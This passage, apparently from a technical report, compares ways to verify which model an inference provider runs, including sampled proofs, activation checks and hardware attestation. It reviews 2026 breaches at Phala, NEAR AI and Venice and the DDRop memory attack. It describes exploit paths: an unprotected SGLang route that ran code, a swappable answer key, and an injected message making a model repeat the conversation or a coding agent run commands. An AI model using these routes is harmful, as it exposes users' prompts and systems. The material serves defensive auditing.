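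To save time, an auditor can check only some of the layers. Wang suggests starting with those where errors affect the output most. Tampering in an unchecked layer goes unnoticed, and a host that can predict which layers will be checked can change the others without being caught. The auditor should therefore pick the layers at random, after the host has committed to its results.

Other systems are faster, though their speeds are hard to compare. Reported times for GPT-2 range from 16 seconds to 67 minutes on different hardware. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured 104 seconds for the smallest version and 526 seconds for the large one, with only 16 tokens of context.

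Ong and colleagues estimated that zkLLM, a proof system from 2024, would need 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters, and Karvonen and colleagues repeated the figure. The estimate appears to be about 2,000 times too high because it uses the proving time for a whole text as the time for one token. According to *Sable* (2026), zkLLM takes 30.2 picoseconds per parameter per token. For 13 billion parameters that is 0.39 seconds per token, so the proof reported to take 803 seconds covers about 2,000 tokens.

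*Sable* takes 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per parameter per token on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, a speed partly due to its better GPU. At that rate, proving 2,000 tokens would take 30 to 50 seconds, which is too slow for a chat but acceptable for an occasional audit.

### Proving only a sample of the computation

A protocol published by Anchuri and colleagues in March 2026 reduces the work of verification by checking very little of the computation. The host commits to all of its activations. The buyer then picks a random path through the network, with one neuron in each layer from the output back to the input. For each neuron on the path, the host reveals the neuron's value, inputs and weights, and the buyer checks the sum.

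On Llama 2 7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the check 12.4 milliseconds, and the proof was about 3.4 megabytes. zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof on the same machine. In a comparison on 25 texts, Llama 2 and its chat version differed measurably on every path. None of the attempts to forge activations came close to passing in about 3.5 million checks.

These tests cover substitution and a few kinds of forgery, and the researchers say that protection against arbitrary cheating is still partly unsolved. If a host falsifies one neuron in a layer of 4,096, a random path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of catching it. To catch it 95% of the time, the buyer would need about 12,300 paths, or 42 gigabytes of proof if each path took 3.4 megabytes. The check also needs some tolerance, because an exact comparison would reject honest hosts over rounding differences. It is unclear how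 well the check detects lower precision, because the language-model tests compared only the base and chat versions.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that systems such as NanoZK prove a whole-number version of the model, while hosts run floating-point arithmetic. The results can diverge on long texts, and then an honest host can't produce a valid proof. FlashProve-Next leaves the serving software's arithmetic unchanged and records values during the run. Afterwards, the host proves a random sample of the steps, each starting from the values recorded just before it. Each step has its own small allowance for rounding, so errors don't build up from one step to the next.

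By default, a host can get just under half of the computation wrong, and choose just under half of the tokens improperly, and still pass. Song set the limits there because the usual ways of saving money affect far more than half. Serving another model makes nearly every step wrong, and quantizing all of the model's matrix multiplications made at least 68% of them wrong. Stricter limits cost more:

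| Share that may be wrong | Steps sampled | Relative proving cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 615 | 1.95 |
| 20% | 981 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 2,073 | 6.6 |

The sample is large because a host could keep generating proofs until one happened to sample only correct steps. If half the steps are wrong, the chance that 105 samples all miss them is $0.5^{105}$. Song uses three groups of 105, which keeps the risk negligible even after $2^{64}$ attempts.

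A proof for Qwen3 0.6B, a tiny model by current standards, took 450 seconds on a GPU in a mode that takes part of its randomness from outside and needs only 153 samples. Song also reports 1.49 seconds for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, but that figure covers only one part of the proof.

In almost 4 million checks of honest computation on five models, the rounding allowance caused no false rejections. By the 3/n rule, the false rejection rate could still be as high as about one in a million per step, or roughly one in 4,000 for a proof with 315 steps. Song's target is one false rejection in a million proofs. The design also assumes that each GPU program keeps its rounding error within a stated limit, but Song's measurements contradicted that assumption in one configuration.

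Song explicitly excludes small text edits by a host that has done the full computation. Adding one malicious command to a long reply is such an edit, so this proof can't replace the sandbox test.

Two related designs also check only a sample. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditor picks requests at random, and the host must prove how far its token scores were from the claimed model's. The design in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recomputes sampled blocks inside protected hardware, so clients can check closed models without seeing the weights.

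### Choosing a method

The methods differ most in how much they ask of the host:

| Method | What the host has to do | Cost per answer | Substituted model | Low precision | Edited text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR at temperature 0 | Nothing | One pass through the reference | Should catch it | Catches it with enough tokens | Can reveal unlikely tokens |
| Token-DiFR with a seed | Accept seeds and use known sampling code | One pass through the reference | Should catch it | Catches it with enough tokens | Can reveal unlikely tokens |
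| TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR | Record activations and send up to about 8 bytes per token in most cases | One pass through the reference | Catches it unless the host also runs the real model | Catches it within a few tokens if the threshold fits the model | Misses it |
| NanoZK | Generate a proof for every layer | About 14 minutes for GPT-2 (projected) | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it if the buyer also checks the choice of tokens |
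| Random path check | Commit to activations and answer challenges | Milliseconds, plus 3.4 MB of data | Caught it in tests | Unclear | Not guaranteed |
| FlashProve-Next | Record the computation and prove a sample | 450 seconds for a 0.6-billion-parameter model | Catches it | Catches it if most steps are affected | Misses small edits |

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether Token-DiFR detects altered settings and precision, but not whether it detects a different model. A different model should be easier to detect than a 4-bit copy, because more of its tokens differ from the reference model's.

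Only the first method works on an anonymous provider that won't cooperate. Its API charges are a few cents per 10,000 tokens at typical prices. Renting GPUs to run the reference costs more, but a buyer who already has a self-hosted copy for the rank test can use it for both.

The other methods make more sense for a marketplace, which can require every host to install the same software and can spread the cost of checking over many customers. Two companies with an interest in such markets have worked on them. TOPLOC came mostly from people at Prime Intellect, and inference.net published LOGIC, which compares the host's 20 highest log probabilities at sampled positions with the reference's. It isn't clear whether either company, or any other compute market, routinely runs these checks on paying customers' requests. A buyer should ask the market which requests it checks, how often, and what happens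 to a host that fails.

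## Hardware attestation of what a provider runs

Recomputing answers requires a trusted copy of the model, and cryptographic proofs are still too slow for routine use. With attestation, special hardware signs a statement of which software a machine is running, and the buyer's program checks the statement before sending a prompt. Providers such as Phala, NEAR AI and Venice sell access to models this way, usually as "private" or "confidential" inference. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) puts such providers' share of OpenRouter's tokens at 0.5% or less.

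### How the check works

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a machine that the processor isolates from everything else, including the operating system and its administrator. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory with keys the host never has. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, and Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs can extend the protection to the GPU and its connection to the processor.

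Isolation alone doesn't tell the buyer what is running inside. The hardware therefore computes a hash of the software image as it loads, called a measurement. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* describes how a client, the program on the buyer's computer, can use it:

1. The client sends a fresh random number, so that the host can't reply with an old statement.
2. The hardware signs a statement containing the measurement, the random number and a public key that belongs to the protected machine. The signature traces back to the chip maker.
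3. The client verifies the signature and compares the measurement with the one it expects from the published source code.
4. Only then does the client send the prompt, over a connection secured with that key. The host can pass the encrypted prompt along but can't read it.

According to the same paper, existing attested gateways let the client check the attestation only after sending its prompt, by which time a dishonest host could already have read the prompt.

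A correct measurement identifies the code but doesn't show that the code is safe. Someone still has to read the source and confirm that building it produces the same measurement.

### What the statement has to cover

The hardware measures only what loads first, so the rest depends on a chain of checks. In Cai and colleagues' design, the hardware measures the operating system's core, start-up files and start-up command. A program in the start-up files then verifies the disk, and the serving software verifies the hash of the weights. *Attestable Audit* (2026) adds that hash to the signed evidence. The buyer can trust the hash, having already verified the code that computed it.

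To mean "this model, unaltered", the evidence has to cover five things:

| Part | What the buyer checks | What a host could do if it isn't covered |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Their hash matches the developer's files | Serve a smaller or backdoored model |
| Serving software | The measurement matches the published source | Copy prompts or rewrite answers |
| Prompt template | It matches the developer's template | Add hidden instructions |
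| Configuration | Start-up options, scripts and settings match the published ones | Turn on a debug mode or load extra code |
| Keys | The keys for both the prompt and the answer are tied to the two ends of the connection | Read or change the traffic on the way |

If a host quantizes a model itself, the hash of its weights will differ from the developer's. A buyer can check the host's hash only if the host publishes the converted file or a way to reproduce it.

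Configuration is easy to overlook. The security company Trail of Bits reports in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) that WhatsApp's system loaded some settings after the hardware had taken the measurement. A malicious insider could have used those settings to load harmful code without changing the measurement.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes the weights once at start-up and reuses the result, which saves time. But if the serving software can replace the weights while running, the start-up hash may no longer match the model that answers. The buyer therefore has to check that the measured software either prevents such a replacement or records a new hash.

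### The cost in speed

Confidential mode slows a model mainly because the machine must encrypt traffic between the processor and the GPU, and between GPUs. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 with and without protection. With one request at a time, protection reduced throughput from 117 to 99 tokens per second, or 15%. With 64 requests at once, which is closer to a busy provider's load, throughput fell from 971 to 943, or 3%, and the wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds, or 16%. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured throughput losses of 4% to 8% on H100s, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer inputs.

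The slowdown appears to be even smaller on newer hardware. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, report a performance loss of 1% to 3% on well-configured B200 GPUs. Standard serving software lost 30% to 40%, which they attribute to avoidable configurations. Each command to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, each step took 2.4 times as long in confidential mode. Bundling the commands reduced the slowdown to 4%.

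Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which probably has a commercial interest in low figures, and they did not measure attestation or start-up time. But their results broadly match the earlier ones, so speed is a weak excuse for not offering attestation if a provider already has suitable GPUs.

### Phala: protection that was turned off

In November 2026, Dragos's canaries exposed a breach at Phala, which runs only TEE-based services. Miller says the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode. Citing Phala's incident report, Miller says the attack also depended on a breach of Phala's monitoring dashboard, which the TEE did not protect.

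Phala's setup therefore bypassed the hardware, which did not itself fail. Miller argues that a properly used TEE should have stopped the attack. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar problems, in which Phala's production traffic passed through software left in a development bypass mode.

Most of the people whose prompts reached Phala probably could not check its attestation themselves. According to Miller, most of Phala's traffic came from OpenRouter, which sent it 40 to 75 billion tokens a day until 11 November. An aggregator reads each request, so its customers depend on it to check the provider's attestation. Miller adds that the three providers OpenRouter removed without naming were apparently Phala, AtlasCloud and GMICloud.

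Another incident at Phala affected protected machines that customers rent to run their own programs. According to Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026), a flaw in its management interface let an attacker add a malicious start-up script to some of these machines. The script may have read secrets after the machines decrypted them. Phala dates the first confirmed change to 22:26 on 31 May and the first customer report to 14:47 on 1 June, before its own monitoring had detected anything. Again, the attacker bypassed the hardware instead of breaking it. Checking the attestation again after a restart would have revealed the script only if the evidence covered start-up scripts.

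### NEAR AI: attested code with a flaw

The protected machine at NEAR AI was running the published software, but that software was unsafe. The company served models with SGLang, an open-source program that has a control route for updating a model's weights. Data sent to that route can run as code. An administrator password is supposed to protect the route, but Miller found that NEAR AI's published configurations never set one. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker exploited a flaw to get through NEAR AI's proxy, the program in front of SGLang, and ran malicious code.

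NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that on 8 November the attacker could have observed requests on the affected server, including confidential ones. The attacker also reached other systems and downloaded account details for about 100 users. Chat history, settings and logs leaked from 18 AI agents, but those agents ran on an older system without a TEE. The company found no sign that the attacker had accessed its chat product's stored conversations or uploaded files.

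The hardware worked as designed, but the code it attested was flawed. NEAR AI explains in its report that confidential computing keeps data from the operator but doesn't protect against vulnerabilities in the software inside. A buyer could have checked the measurement correctly and still had their prompt exposed. Someone who can run code on the server could presumably also change answers, though NEAR AI reports only that requests were visible.

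NEAR AI has installed a fix on all its inference servers and replaced its credentials. But in The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026), Khandelwal writes that the company hadn't said whether it contacted the people whose requests passed through the affected server, or whether that server handled chats from Leo, the Brave browser's assistant. Leo uses NEAR AI's protected machines for one of its models.

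### Venice: a key outside the encryption

Venice passes encrypted prompts to protected machines at other companies. The machine encrypts its answer with the user's key, which Venice's system sent in a plain header outside the encryption. Venice's server rewrote that header on every request. An insider, or someone who had broken into the server, could have replaced the user's key with their own and read the answer.

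KTibow, the security researcher who reported the flaw, added that Venice or Phala could insert a message telling the model to repeat the whole conversation, which would expose the user's prompts as well as the answers. An attacker with the answer in plain text could probably also change it and encrypt it again for the user, unless the client could verify that the answer came from the protected machine. That would let the attacker inject commands into a coding agent.

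KTibow reported a weakness but no known theft. The flaw was in how the parties exchanged keys, so again the hardware did not fail. A client could not have detected the problem from a valid attestation of the model server unless it also checked that the key for the answer was its own.

### What volunteer auditors caught and missed

Attestation lets outsiders inspect a service without the operator's permission, provided the code is public. An auditor retrieves the signed evidence, compares its measurements with those of the published code, then reads the code and looks for anything the host could change without changing the evidence. Public logs of past attestations can also show what ran on an earlier date.

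teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for NEAR AI, had reviewed every NEAR AI software image since July. In August, its reviewers noted that SGLang's control routes required no password. In September, they noted that only NEAR AI's proxy stood between those routes and outside requests. But they didn't notice that one route could run code, or that the proxy had a flaw that let outside requests through. The reviewers had found the most important warning sign two or three months before the attack, so NEAR AI could have prevented it by setting a password.

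Volunteers did worse with Venice: in four reviews since March, including one by Miller, they examined the code containing the header flaw and missed it. Several reviews of the same code are weaker evidence than they seem, because reviewers can overlook the same flaws.

Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, zkSecurity's 2025 audit of dstack, which both Phala and NEAR AI use. Two consultants spent less than three weeks on it and reviewed parts of two codebases. For comparison, Trail of Bits found 28 issues in WhatsApp's system, eight of them severe. Miller also knows of no private-inference provider whose bug bounty covers this software.

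A smaller protected program is easier to audit. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* presents a router that handles prompts in only 851 lines of protected code. In a test with ten planted violations of the router's security rules, one ordinary coding agent found eight and another found all ten. That result probably doesn't carry over to a complete model server, which needs far more code than a program that only forwards text.

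### Physical attacks on the hardware

None of the 2026 incidents compromised the hardware, but researchers have done so in the laboratory. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes an attack that uses a circuit board costing less than $200. The attacker needs control of the server's software and brief physical access to insert the board between the processor and a memory module.

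The attack works because the processor encrypts its memory but cannot check whether the contents are up to date. The board blocks selected writes, and the processor then reads old data as if it were current. On Intel's TDX, the researchers used this to read a protected machine's memory and to overwrite its launch measurement. A machine under the attacker's control could then pass the buyer's check as if it were running trusted software.

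Earlier attacks were more limited. TEE.fail could only read data from the DDR5 memory that current servers use, while Battering RAM could alter data but worked only on the older DDR4.

An operator who owns the servers has physical access to them, which an outside hacker rarely has. DDRop is therefore a much bigger concern with an anonymous operator than with a tenant in a guarded data centre.

One response is to verify where the machine is. Proof of Cloud tries to show that a protected machine belongs to a known cloud operator, even if the operator doesn't support such checks. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains that this is needed because Google Cloud's attestations for TDX and SEV-SNP contained no real endorsement from Google as the operator. Phala, the vendor of another system, claims that it can detect and revoke relocated hardware immediately.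 Such checks would make it safer to use an anonymous company that rents machines in a known data centre, but they wouldn't help with a GPU in a stranger's home.

### Relying on attestation when the operator is anonymous

With attestation, the buyer has to trust the chip maker, the code and the client's own check instead of the operator's promises, and in principle doesn't need to know who the operator is. Song objects that this makes security depend on the chip maker's master keys, firmware and resistance to leaks, and that the method works only on certain GPUs.

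Unlike spot checks, hardware attestation can cover every request. A provider that passes 300 spot checks could still be cheating on about 1% of requests. If attestation works, the measured software handles all traffic on the connection, so the host can't switch to a smaller model when it is busy or inject code only for certain users. Attestation can also protect prompts from being copied, which testing the answers can't do.

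Some risks remain even if attestation works as intended. The host can still see the length and timing of messages. Attestation also can't detect a backdoor already in the developer's weights, and it doesn't stop a model from making mistakes.

The argument against relying on hardware attestation is that these systems have many parts, and a gap in any one of them is enough to undermine the guarantee. Phala, NEAR AI and Venice all had serious problems within a month, and volunteers had reported warning signs at two of them beforehand. A buyer who only sees a "TEE" label on a website, and whose software never checks the evidence, has little more than the provider's word.

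Attestation is worth paying a few percent more for if the client checks it before sending each prompt, the evidence covers all five parts in the table, and the machine is in a data centre where the operator can't tamper with it. If an anonymous operator owns the hardware, attestation is much weaker evidence because the operator has the access that DDRop requires. In either case, buyers should keep passwords out of prompts and run coding agents in a sandbox.

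Attestation also makes a provider easier to test. An ordinary host can fail an equality test for many innocent reasons, such as differences in templates, precision and settings. If the provider publishes its exact configuration and attests to it, the tester can run the reference the same way, and any large difference that remains is much harder to attribute to an innocent cause.
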